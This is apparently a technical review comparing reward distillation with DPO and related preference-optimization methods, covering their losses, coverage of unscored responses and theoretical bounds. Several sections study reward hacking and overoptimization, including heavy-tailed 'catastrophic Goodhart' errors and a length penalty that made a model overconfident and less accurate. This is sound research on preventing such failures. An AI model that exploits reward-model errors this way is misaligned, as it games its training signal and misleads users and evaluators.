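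The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training went on. With imperfect reward models, the true score levelled off earlier and could fall. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and none of the four was best for every language model. Training with the highest-variance reward model always raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for this to produce the largest gain in the true score.

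They didn't test distillation, and their theorem covers only policy gradient methods such as RLOO. Small score gaps also produce small updates at first in distillation. Lowering β corrects for this if all the gaps are too small by the same factor, but not if the reward model has compressed some more than others. Developers who choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy could therefore overlook how it spaces its scores, which matters more for distillation than for DPO.

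### Using the scores and the labels together

Viano and colleagues combine the two signals. In their first method, Ratings DPO (RDPO), the reward is the sum of two parts, one learned from the labels and one given by the scores. With s for the score gap between the preferred and the rejected response, and Δ for the implicit reward gap, the loss is

−log σ( Δ − (β/β₁) · s )

The parameter β₁ sets how heavily the loss weights the scores, with smaller values giving them more weight. If β₁ is very large, the score term vanishes and the loss becomes the DPO loss. With β and β₁ both at 0.1, a pair with a score gap s of 2 starts training with a force of 0.88, compared with 0.50 under DPO. If the scores favour the labelled loser and s is −2, the force is 0.12, which still pushes the model towards the labelled winner, but weakly.

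RDPO's loss keeps falling as Δ grows, as DPO's does, so RDPO lacks the finite optimum that was a main reason for using scores. A variant called RIPO has one because it trains Δ toward (β/β₁) · s + ½ with a squared loss. This is distilled DPO with IPO's constant added to the target.

Changing β₁ also does more than shift trust between scores and labels. If the scores equal the true rewards, both parts of the reward push the policy in the same direction, and the optimum is the one for RLHF with

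β · β₁/(β + β₁)

in place of β. At β = 0.1, that is 0.05 when β₁ is 1/10 and 0.02 when β₁ is 1/40. More trust in the scores therefore also lets the policy drift further from the reference.

The second method, ML-RDPO, adds the DPO loss to the distillation loss:

−log σ(Δ) + (s − Δ)²/(2V)

Viano and colleagues derive ML-RDPO by assuming that each score gap equals the true reward gap plus normally distributed noise with variance V, and that the noise is independent of the label. The loss has separate terms for labels and scores, so a pair without scores can still contribute through its label. In one test with Mistral-7B, ML-RDPO did better than DPO even when only half of the pairs had scores.

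For a single pair, the minimum is at

Δ = s + V · σ(−Δ)

In the main ML-RDPO experiments, V is 1/100, so the label changes the target by less than 0.01. At that setting, ML-RDPO has practically the same optimum as distilled DPO wherever scores are available.

### Why scores could need far fewer pairs

Preference labels carry little information about the size of large reward gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is higher by 10 loses about one comparison in 22,000, and one whose reward is higher by 11 loses about one in 60,000. Distinguishing these gaps using only labels would take tens of thousands of comparisons. With moderately noisy scores, distinguishing a gap of 10 from a gap of 11 is as easy as distinguishing 0 from 1.

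This difference appears in the theory as an exponential. Let R be the largest possible true reward, with the smallest at zero or above, and N the number of pairs. The known guarantee for DPO limits how far the policy can fall short of the best one, as measured by the RLHF objective. The limit is proportional to

√( C · R² · e^(4R) · log(|Π|/δ)/N )

Here |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and C is large if some of these policies favour responses that are rare in the data. For ML-RDPO, Viano and colleagues prove a bound in which R² + V can replace the exponential term:

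√( C · (R² + V) · log(|Π|/δ)/N )

Raising R from 2 to 3 multiplies the number of pairs needed for a given guarantee by about 120 with DPO, but by at most 2.25 with ML-RDPO. If the scores are very noisy, ML-RDPO's bound is exponential in R, like DPO's.

The same proof gives distilled DPO the bound with R² + V, so the scores remove the exponential, and adding the labels only protects against noisy scores. These bounds are upper limits on the error, so they don't prove that DPO needs exponentially many pairs in practice. Other researchers have conjectured that methods using only stored labels can't avoid the exponential.

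RDPO's guarantee makes no assumption about how the errors in the scores are distributed. Let E be the average squared error of the score gaps on pairs drawn from the same source as the training data. With the right β₁, the bound on the shortfall is proportional to the smaller of √(C · E) and the DPO bound. The right β₁ is β times E divided by the corresponding error for DPO, but developers know neither error, so they have to tune β₁ by experiment. The proof also requires Δ − (β/β₁) · s to stay within a fixed range, which the loss does not enforce. Adding a penalty to encourage this improved results slightly on Llama and Mistral models but not on Zephyr.

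These results don't answer the objection about reusing the same labels, because the theory takes the scores as given and assumes their errors are small or average out to zero. A reward model fitted to N labels, like DPO, has to learn large reward gaps from the rare labels that prefer the lower-reward response, and the same argument bounds its error with the same exponential in R. The theoretical gain is available when the scores come from another source, such as people or models that rate responses directly.

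### What happens when the scores are wrong

Viano and colleagues used the GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback as the scores. They first tuned each method on a Zephyr model, which had an AlpacaEval win rate of 15.1% before training. The table shows win rates after training, with standard errors of about 1.5 points or less.

| RDPO, β₁ | Win rate | ML-RDPO, V | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
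| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/50 | 19.1% |
| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
| 1/125 | 15.2% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

Both methods did best at an intermediate setting. When RDPO relied most heavily on the scores, it barely changed the win rate, even though the scores were uncorrupted. Part of the decline may come from the extra drift that a small β₁ allows.

They then used the best settings, β₁ = 1/10 and V = 1/100, for two other models. Across three models and two benchmarks, RDPO had the highest win rate against GPT-4 in three of the six comparisons and was second or third in the rest. ML-RDPO was best in two and RPO in one. Distilled DPO, DPO and IPO never came first. RDPO also did well in direct comparisons with every other method.

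But this is weak evidence that labels add something to scores. In the version of UltraFeedback that Viano and colleagues used, the preferred response is the one with the highest rating, so the labels add almost no information to the scores. This also violates ML-RDPO's assumption that errors in the labels and scores are independent. At V = 1/100, ML-RDPO has nearly the same optimum as distilled DPO, so its better results probably come from differences in training, such as a learning rate ten times as high.

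One experiment tested RDPO with bad scores by swapping the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in 0%, 10% or 30% of the pairs, leaving the labels alone, and training a Llama 3.1 8B model on the result. With high trust in the scores (β₁ = 1/40), performance fell quickly as the share of swapped pairs rose. With less trust (β₁ = 1/10), the swaps made almost no difference. With random noise added to the ratings, the two settings performed about equally when there was little noise, but the lower-trust setting did better when there was a lot, and the same was true for Mistral and Zephyr models.

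The loss explains much of this. For a swapped pair with s = −1, the force toward the correct response at the start is 0.27 with β₁ = 1/10 but only 0.02 with β₁ = 1/40. The correct label therefore has almost no effect on RDPO at the higher trust setting (β₁ = 1/40), but still dominates at the lower one. Distilled DPO doesn't use labels, so its loss would train the policy toward the wrong response in every swapped pair.

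The right amount of trust also varies with the model. For SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, the best β₁ was 0.005, which means 20 times as much trust as for the larger models. The theory doesn't predict this. RDPO clearly beat the other methods at 1.7 billion parameters, but RPO and RIPO did better than RDPO at 135 million.

The swaps and the noise also harm RDPO less than a real reward model's mistakes would. Viano and colleagues corrupted the scores at random and kept the labels correct. A reward model trained on the labels tends to repeat any systematic mistakes in them, and if the scores and the labels both favour the same bad response, no value of β₁ will correct the error.

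### Length bias from the same reward model

Matrenok and colleagues compared scores with labels more cleanly, because their DPO and SimPO runs used labels derived from the same ArmoRM scores that QRPO and REBEL trained on. ArmoRM's developers had trained it to counteract the tendency to favour long answers.

Matrenok and colleagues then checked whether each trained policy had learned to favour longer answers. They took the best Llama model from each method on the Magpie-Air data, had it answer test prompts, and compared the length of each answer with its implicit reward. Because some prompts call for longer answers, they measured length relative to the starting model's answers to the same prompt.

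With DPO, longer answers had higher implicit rewards. SimPO, which corrects for length in its loss, produced shorter answers, but the link between length and reward was just as strong among its answers. QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend.

Matrenok and colleagues suspect that converting scores to labels brings back the length bias. This could happen if the longer response often wins by a tiny margin. REBEL's loss gives a score gap of 0.01 almost no weight, but once the gap is converted to a label, it counts as much as a clear win, and many such labels can train the policy to favor longer responses. This explanation fits QRPO less well, because its ranks on Magpie-Air are based on a single reference sample and so also lose the size of the margin.

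AlpacaEval results also suggest that training with QRPO doesn't always prevent long answers. For the Llama models trained on UltraFeedback, the length correction lowered QRPO's win rate from 65.6% to 49.8%, while it raised REBEL's by about 2 points and DPO's by about 5. QRPO's large drop is consistent with the judge having favored its answers for their length.

The finding agrees with the summarization experiment of Fisch and colleagues, where distilled policies beat DPO on data skewed toward long summaries. But avoiding length bias did not make REBEL better than DPO on AlpacaEval, even when the scores were corrected for length.

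## Responses that were never scored

Distillation can match scores only for responses that the reward model has scored. Under Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues, the distilled policy equals the RLHF optimum if the training pairs cover every possible response. But the TL;DR data have only two summaries per comparison, and UltraFeedback has only four responses per prompt. Distilling from these datasets assumes that matching the scores of a few responses also determines how likely the policy is to produce all the others, and this assumption needs to be tested.

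### What a matched gap leaves open

In the earlier example, A, B and C have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, but C has none. Matching the gap between two rewards doesn't fix their level, so at β = 1 the loss is zero whenever A is 4.53 times as likely as B, whatever the probability of C. The table shows four policies with zero loss and the value of the RLHF objective (average score minus the KL penalty) for two scores that C might have received.

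| A | B | C | Objective if C would score 0 | Objective if C would score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 17% | 4% | 1.55 | 1.68 |
| 66% | 14% | 20% | 1.38 | 1.98 |
| 43% | 10% | 47% | 0.73 | 2.14 |
| 0.8% | 0.2% | 99% | −1.52 | 1.45 |

The untrained policy's objective is 1.30 if C would score 0 and 1.90 if C would score 3. The last policy is worse in both cases, even though it minimizes the distillation loss. Distillation removes the infinite gap between A and B, but the policy can still move probability to C.

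Scoring more responses helps only a little. Scores for four responses determine three log-odds between them, but not their total probability. For real text, this total is tiny. If each scored response has a probability of around 10⁻⁵⁰, almost everything the policy might write is unscored.

Proposition 6 of Fisch and colleagues rules out only some of the bad policies. It considers a single pair, holds the preferred response's probability fixed, and finds the rejected response's probability that minimizes the distillation loss. B should get 14% if A is fixed at 66%, and 0.2% if A is fixed at 0.8%, which leaves 99% for C in the second case. The proposition therefore excludes policies that keep A but drive B to zero, as DPO's optimum does, but it takes A's probability as given. Fisch and colleagues describe the setting as simplistic and the result as comforting. "Comforting" seems too generous,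 because the result allows the policy in the last row of the table.

Pipano and colleagues found a related problem in DPO. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective is supposed to cover all responses, but they prove that an objective that penalizes drift only on the stored responses leads to the same DPO loss. The same reasoning applies to distillation, because under either objective the optimal implicit reward gaps between stored responses equal the score gaps. The two optimal policies can still differ greatly. If C would score 3, its optimal probability is 47% under the full penalty and 92% under the restricted one.

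They also prove that under the restricted objective, each stored response falls to at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some unseen response would score at least as high. This condition is easy to meet because only two responses are stored and all other possible text is unseen. The proof applies to optimal policies, not necessarily to the ones that training finds.

### The under-constrained fit

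Rafailov and colleagues made the general argument in 2024, using a matrix with one row per comparison and one column for every combination of a prompt and a response. Each row has +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this matrix by the policy's log-ratios gives all the gaps that enter the loss. Because the matrix has far more columns than rows, many different policies produce the same gaps. For instance, lowering the log-probabilities of all the stored responses to a prompt by the same amount and moving the freed probability to unseen responses leaves every gap unchanged.

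A toy example has three responses and two contradictory labels, one ranking the first response above the second and the other ranking the second above the first. The DPO loss is lowest when these two responses are equally likely. A policy that splits all its probability evenly between them therefore minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third response, which appears in no comparison.

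The contradiction is needed only because DPO's loss has no finite minimum without one. Under distillation, the score gaps are already finite, so even a single scored pair has infinitely many exact solutions. A score changes the target for a row of the matrix but not the row itself.

Rafailov and colleagues then trained a small recurrent network on a decision tree with three choices at each of three steps, or 27 possible paths. They fine-tuned it on three of the paths and then trained it on one preference between two of those. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC at three values of β. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the preference data, often to just a few of them. The DPO runs varied a lot, and some kept much of the probability on the preferred path.

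The IPO result matters most here because IPO is reward distillation with the same score gap for every pair. Its squared loss has a finite target, but that did not keep the probability on the paths it was trained on. However, Rafailov and colleagues deliberately used extremely little data, a single preference, and the tree has no equivalent of a language model's tendency to give sensible sentences higher probability.

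### What the network fills in

The best defence of the premise is that a real policy cannot set each response's probability separately. Suppose the implicit reward is one parameter times some feature of the text, and the feature is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Matching the gap between A and B sets the parameter to 1, which also fixes C's probability at 4%. If the reward model would have given C a 0, the policy has reached the RLHF optimum even though C was never scored, but if it would have given C a 3, then 4% is much too low.

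*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* generalizes the favourable case. If the true reward is a weighted sum of a limited number of known features, enough exact score gaps determine the weights, and therefore the whole policy. The responses then only need to cover the features, not every possible text. Language models are somewhere between this case and a policy with a separate parameter for every response, and nobody knows their features in advance.

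There is indirect evidence that distilled policies handle unscored responses reasonably well. Fisch and colleagues tested their distilled policies on new summaries of held-out posts. None of these summaries had been scored during training, yet the policies still improved on the starting model. This would be unlikely if training left their behavior on unscored responses unconstrained. However, the results are averages at the best checkpoint, and they don't show how much probability the policies gave to text unlike the scored summaries.

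More direct measurements come mainly from DPO. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that when stored responses lose probability, much of the loss comes from a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, other tokens must become more likely at those positions. The policy may therefore shift toward text that begins like a stored response and then departs from it at one token.

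Rafailov and colleagues suggest how this problem could become severe. A model builds a response one token at a time, so the value of a partial response depends on every possible continuation, including ones that never occur in the data. When β is small, that value is close to the value of the best continuation alone, and one overrated token can inflate it. They offer this as a possible explanation for why policies with accurate implicit rewards can still write poorly, but did not isolate the effect in an experiment.

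Testing on new pairs might not reveal the problem. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that a policy can rank new pairs correctly without writing better responses, because both responses in a pair can lose probability.

### Absolute targets

Methods such as QRPO, which set a separate target for each response, correct the absolute probabilities of the scored responses. In the example, the right targets would put A at 78% and B at 17%, leaving 4% for C. If a thousand unscored responses shared that 4%, the targets would not determine how it was divided among them. With real text, unscored responses hold nearly all of the policy's probability.

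Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, fix the level in another way. They rewrite the DPO loss as two terms, one that uses the labels and one that keeps the policy near the reference. The second term needs no labels, so it can cover all responses. They argue that DPO goes wrong by computing this second term on the labelled pairs alone. Their method, PRO, restores the full term by treating all unseen responses as a single response, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones.

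If an optimum exists, the probability of every unseen response under the full version provably changes by the same factor. Labelled responses with above-average preference scores change by a larger factor, and those with below-average scores by a smaller one. This rules out the policy that gives C a 99% probability, because it makes C five times as likely as before and A about 60 times less likely. The proof assumes a completely flexible policy and a penalty that gives every response some weight.

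Grouping the unseen responses loses part of this guarantee, because it fixes only their total probability. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed total stops the probability of any single unseen response from growing indefinitely. But for long responses the total is close to 1 both before and after training, so this limit is very loose.

In experiments comparing DPO with PRO, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters trained with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues wrote much longer responses as training went on, and its win rate fell. With PRO, response length and win rate both stayed steady. KTO's responses also grew, from an average length of 114 to 236, and its win rate fell by 6.6 points, even though KTO trains on single responses labelled good or bad and so should have avoided the problem. Avoiding a loss based on pairs is therefore not enough to prevent it.

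A harsher test discarded 99% of the responses labelled good. PRO's win rate was then only 5.6%, and the model produced repetitive, meaningless text. Making β 10 or 100 times larger did not solve this, but giving more weight to the term that covers all responses raised the win rate to 57.2%.

PRO can also use numerical scores, though it does not match score gaps directly. Guo and colleagues trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback with two or four scored responses per prompt. Using four instead of two raised accuracy from 45.9% to 49.5% on TruthfulQA and from 30.8% to 32.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but did not change it on ARC.

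### A pull towards the reference

Fisch and colleagues' second version of distillation adds a small multiple of KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the loss. This penalty reverses the order of the two policies in the usual KL term, and it becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to responses that are common under the reference policy. When its weight is tiny, it serves only to choose among policies that match the scores. In the example, it selects the second row of the table, where C keeps its original 20%.

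This fixes the worst case but adds no information about C. C's probability should be 4% if it would score 0 and 47% if it would score 3, so 20% is a cautious default. The penalty also has to use samples that represent the reference policy. For one of their proofs, Fisch and colleagues estimate the penalty from the stored responses alone. If only A and B were stored, a penalty estimated this way would push C's probability to zero.

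Good training often requires some unseen responses to gain probability, so preventing such gains can make the model worse. *C2-DPO* (2025) adds constraints that keep the probabilities of both stored responses from collapsing. It also reports that the best models usually made some of the unseen responses more likely.

A larger β seems to keep a DPO policy's responses closer to the reward model's training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measured this distance using the reward model's internal states and found that it fell consistently as β rose. But the scores that several reward models trained for the same task gave these responses differed more from one another, so being closer to the training data did not make the scores more certain.

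### Scoring what the policy writes

On-policy training scores responses sampled from the current policy, so the responses the policy is most likely to produce are usually scored next. If the policy gives C a probability of 99%, about 2% of sampled pairs would compare C with A or B, or about 10 pairs in a batch of 512. If C would score 0, the score gap between A and C is 2, but the implicit reward gap is −5.7, so each comparison of these two has a squared error of about 59. Most of the loss then comes from a mistake that the stored data did not reveal.

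*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* calculates how much this can save when training on labels. Its coverage coefficient C is large when the starting policy rarely produces responses that reveal what the best policy should do. To get within ε of the best policy's parameters, any method that uses only labelled pairs from the starting policy needs, in the worst case, a number of pairs proportional to

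C/ε²

On-policy DPO pays for poor coverage mostly in the early rounds, because each round's policy produces more informative pairs for the next. Apart from factors for the size of the parameters, it needs about

log(1/ε) · max(1/ε², C)

These results assume Bradley-Terry preferences, labels that follow the true preferences, and a policy built from known features. The first batch must also be large enough to learn from, so on-policy sampling does not help if the starting policy almost never produces a good response.

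The paper also covers distillation by score matching, which has a faster rate than learning from labels because exact score gaps have no labelling noise. One version it recommends samples from the latest policy while keeping the original reference. In the paper's experiments, on-policy distillation did better than off-policy distillation and improved steadily from round to round, while some existing methods got worse.

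### Guarantees under partial coverage

When new samples can't be collected, one theoretical approach is pessimism, which means preferring responses that are good even under an unfavourable reading of the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that choosing the option with the highest estimate is safe only if the data cover every option well. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 1, give or take 0.1, and response C has 1.2, give or take 2. C has the higher estimate, but a pessimist compares the lower ends, 0.9 and −0.8, and picks A. With pessimism, the data need to cover only the policy one hopes to match.

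Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measure this coverage with a coefficient. They sum π\*(y|x)²/π_data(y|x) over all responses to a prompt, then average over prompts, where π\* is the policy to match and π_data is the source of the stored responses. If the data consist of responses A and B in equal parts, a policy that gives A 80% of the time and B 20% has a coefficient of 1.36. A policy that sometimes gives a third response, C, has an infinite coefficient because C is not in the data. Guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coefficient of any policy, while guarantees for pessimistic methods depend only on the coefficient of π\*.

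The requirement can be somewhat weaker for the ordinary rule. In *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), the data need only cover responses that some reward function in the chosen class would rank first. If no function in the class could rank gibberish first, the data would not need to include gibberish. But nobody can check this for a large neural network, and the paper notes that pessimism is harder to implement.

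The main results for offline training rest on quite different assumptions:

| Method | What the data must cover | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward distillation | Every possible response | Training reaches the exact minimum |
| χPO, which replaces DPO's KL penalty with a stricter one | The policy to match | The stored responses come from the reference policy |
| DPO with an imitation term | The policy to match | A known policy resembles the source of the responses |
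| PEPO | The policy to match | Finite lists of prompts and responses |

PEPO, by Barla and colleagues, splits the preference data, trains a separate DPO-style policy on each part, and gives a response a high probability only if all the policies do. If the policies drift to different unseen responses, none of those responses gets a high probability. The method's guarantee doesn't require knowing where the data came from, but its error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, so it is of no practical use for real text.

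The experiments are more persuasive. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many other models. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off once it combined enough policies. The best win rates on a Llama model and a Mistral model were 76.1% and 87.2% for PEPO, 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO, and 69.7% and 72.4% for DPO with imitation.

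Pipano and colleagues also tested χPO on summaries that their Llama model had not written, where the method's main assumption fails. Even so, χPO's win rate fell only from 51.2% after one pass to 48.3% after four, a far smaller decline than DPO's.

All three pessimistic methods in the table train on labels. The closest equivalent for score matching is the version of distillation that uses several reward models. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) lists the work of Fisch and colleagues among methods that resist overoptimization under various notions of coverage. But their theorem about several reward models applies only to policies that match one of those models on every possible response, and their result for the version with the added pull has the same full-coverage condition as Theorem 1. Neither result shows what happens when the reward models have scored only a few responses per prompt.

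## Where the reward model's errors go

If developers could score every possible response, coverage would no longer be a problem. By Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues, a distilled policy that matched all the score gaps would then be the RLHF optimum for the same reward model and β, so it would inherit the reward model's errors. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward comes from a learned model. Distillation relies on the same kind of model, so on this view it only moves the problem from the policy's loss to the reward model.

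### What an exact copy inherits

The reward model's score for a response is the true score plus an error. The optimal policy depends on the exponential of the score, so the error enters as a separate factor:

π(y|x) ∝ π_true(y|x) · exp(error(x, y)/β)

π_true is the policy that exact distillation would produce from the true scores. If the reward model makes the same error on every response to a prompt, the error cancels out. But if it overrates a single response by 3, the odds of that response against any correctly scored one are higher than under π_true by a factor of about 20 at β = 1, 400 at β = 0.5 and 10¹³ at β = 0.1.

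In the earlier example, A, B and C had reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose those are the true scores, but the reward model scores C as 3 instead of 0.

| Policy | A, B and C | Average score from the reward model | Average true score | Average true score if the reward model had been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.90 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
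| β = 1 | 43%, 10%, 47% | 2.38 | 0.96 | 1.74 |
| β = 0.5 | 25%, 2%, 73% | 2.71 | 0.52 | 1.91 |

The true score falls even though the two trained policies have a distillation loss of zero and all their gaps are finite. No probability has moved to unscored responses, because every response is scored.

Whether it falls depends on how the errors relate to quality. A small increase in 1/β changes the policy's average true score by that increase times

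Var(true score) + Cov(true score, error)

where both terms refer to the responses the policy currently produces. The variance is never negative. The covariance is negative when the reward model tends to overrate bad responses, and the true score falls once this outweighs the variance. For the untrained policy in the example, the two terms are 0.61 and −0.78, so the decline begins immediately.

When the error is smaller, the decline comes later. If the reward model overrates C by 2.1, the true score rises from 1.30 to 1.34 at β = 1, then falls to 0.96 at β = 0.1 and approaches zero as β shrinks further. The same rise and fall appeared in the gold and proxy experiment of 2022.

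### Errors unrelated to quality

If the errors are independent of quality, their covariance with the true score is zero and stays at zero during training, because the exponential factor splits into one part for the true score and one for the error. The true score then keeps rising as long as responses differ in quality.

Take true scores that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of s. Exact distillation gives

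gain in the reward model's score: (1 + s²)/β

gain in the true score: 1/β

KL divergence from the reference policy: (1 + s²)/(2β²)

With s = 1 and β = 1, the measured score rises by 2 and the true score by 1. At β = 0.5 the gains are 4 and 2, so half of the measured gain is real in both cases. At a given β, the noise doesn't reduce the true gain, but it makes the policy drift further to achieve it. At a given KL divergence, the policy therefore achieves only 71% of the true gain that a perfect reward model would allow when s = 1, and 32% when s = 3.

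Aouad and colleagues used real reward models to measure the ideal policy's gold score. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, weighted each response by exp(proxy score / β), and computed the average gold score under those weights. Exact distillation would produce this average if the sampled responses were the only ones possible.

The best gold score these reweighted policies reached grew with the amount of preference data in almost the same way as for best-of-n sampling. The pattern also held, though a little less closely, when simulated annotator noise changed about a third of the labels. But a pool of 8,192 equally weighted responses can't produce a KL divergence above 9, so the experiment doesn't test very rare responses with very large errors.

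### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rare, large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

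If the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ responses. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 responses also raises its average score by at least 10, but at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 10 would take a KL divergence of 50.

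Almost all of this policy's responses are the same as before, so their true quality hasn't changed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning an enormous score with no real improvement, but they don't claim that training will necessarily produce such a policy. Exact distillation would be worse. At β = 1, an error of 1,000 multiplies a response's odds by exp(1,000), which easily offsets a starting probability of one in a billion, so the policy would produce almost nothing except its most overrated responses.

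Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are like this, using one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the Llama model and a score less than 0.03 higher. That is very little reward for such a large divergence, so these sequences would be a poor way to exploit the reward model. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and two reward models are a small sample.

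Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the true score grows without limit as β approaches zero. But Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption is the one that fails, which can happen in subtle ways.

In one of their examples, true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses with a quality between −1 and 1, and there are no errors elsewhere. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the reward model looks unbiased. But the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses with lucky errors, and picking ever higher scores never raises the average quality above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is really 1, because the better of the middling responses need less luck to reach a given score. Either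 way, the improvement stops.)

### A learned reward model in place of the judge

In most of the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the judge that evaluated the policies also supplied the training scores, so there were no reward model errors for the policies to learn. They then repeated the on-policy runs with a reward model they had trained on the judge's preference labels. The table shows how often on the chat prompts the judge preferred the trained policy's response to the starting model's.

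| Model | Loss | Scores from the judge | Scores from the learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | KL version | 78.6% | 57.3% |
| 8B | Squared error | 77.9% | 57.3% |
| 70B | KL version | 85.7% | 52.9% |
| 70B | Squared error | 78.5% | 52.6% |

A policy that had learned nothing would score 50%, so almost all of the benefit disappeared at 70 billion parameters. The choice of loss had made a 7-point difference with the judge's scores, but it no longer mattered. During training, the learned reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization.

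Offline DPO, trained directly on the judge's labels, won 81.7% of comparisons at 70 billion parameters. On-policy training against a reward model learned from the same kind of labels did nearly 29 points worse. Sun and colleagues conclude that simply fitting a reward model to the preference data is probably not enough for online methods, and that offline methods can compete when no better reward model is available. They ran each 70-billion-parameter setting only once, but the 8-billion-parameter runs, with three repetitions, show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

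This experiment comes close to testing reward distillation, since its on-policy squared loss is the distillation loss applied to fresh samples. But the main results don't include an offline run with the learned reward model. If a policy trained to match the learned scores on stored responses had done as badly, the cause would be the scores themselves. If it had come close to DPO's 81.7%, the cause would be letting the policy generate new text for a weak reward model to score.

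### No feedback on new text

The second possibility is the best reason to think that offline distillation avoids part of the problem. The reward model scores the stored responses once, before training, and does not score the policy's own outputs. If the policy produces a response that the reward model would overrate, that response receives no high score to reinforce it.

Suppose that one in 10,000 responses from the reference policy is odd in some way that makes the reward model score it 3 points above all the others. At β = 0.2, such odd responses would make up 99.7% of the RLHF optimum's output. On-policy training can reach that optimum because each odd response that receives a high score makes the next one more likely. A stored dataset of 30,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy would contain only about six odd responses, and the policy would have to generalize from those six to learn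 to produce them often.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much less reliable a reward model becomes on new kinds of text. They trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training responses, and counted a response as "supported" if every token in it was possible according to this model. They then paired each response that a policy generated during RLHF with one from the initial policy, and checked whether the proxy reward model ranked the pair the same way as a gold model.

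The proxy was right on 75.9% of the supported pairs, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58.1% of the unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses also grew during training, so on-policy training increasingly relied on scores that were only slightly better than chance. Dai and colleagues respond by giving unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during reinforcement learning, which keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably. Offline distillation avoids the unreliable scores more simply, because it doesn't score unsupported responses.

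Because the reward model scores only stored summaries, it can't correct the policy's new ones, even where its scores would be reliable. Suppose that every stored summary has between one and three sentences, and that each extra sentence adds a point to both the true score and the reward model's score. A policy can match these scores perfectly by learning that every sentence is worth a point, and then write ten-sentence summaries that nobody wants. The reward model made no mistake on the stored summaries, and it might even have given the long ones low scores, but the policy wrote them after the scoring had finished.

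Nguyen and colleagues report that in earlier experiments by Tang and colleagues, online and offline alignment methods both overoptimized, and the offline methods lost more quality. Those experiments show that a policy can deteriorate without any reward model to exploit, though they did not test distillation, which has finite targets.

### Finding and correcting the errors

Fisch and colleagues claim that explicit reward models are easier to understand and regularize, and distillation also has this advantage. All the targets are saved in a file before policy training begins, so developers can look for extreme values, check whether long answers get higher scores, correct the scores, or replace the reward model with a newly trained one.

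But correcting a known bias can create a new problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. They compared penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
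| Confidence the model expressed in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty made responses shorter, as intended, and scores on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But when the model had to produce an answer itself, it became more confident and much less accurate. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether the answer was right. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the change to optimization pressure moving from one flaw in the reward model to another, since reward models tend to favour confident answers and cutting words discourages hedging. Shorter answers may also leave less room for reasoning, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

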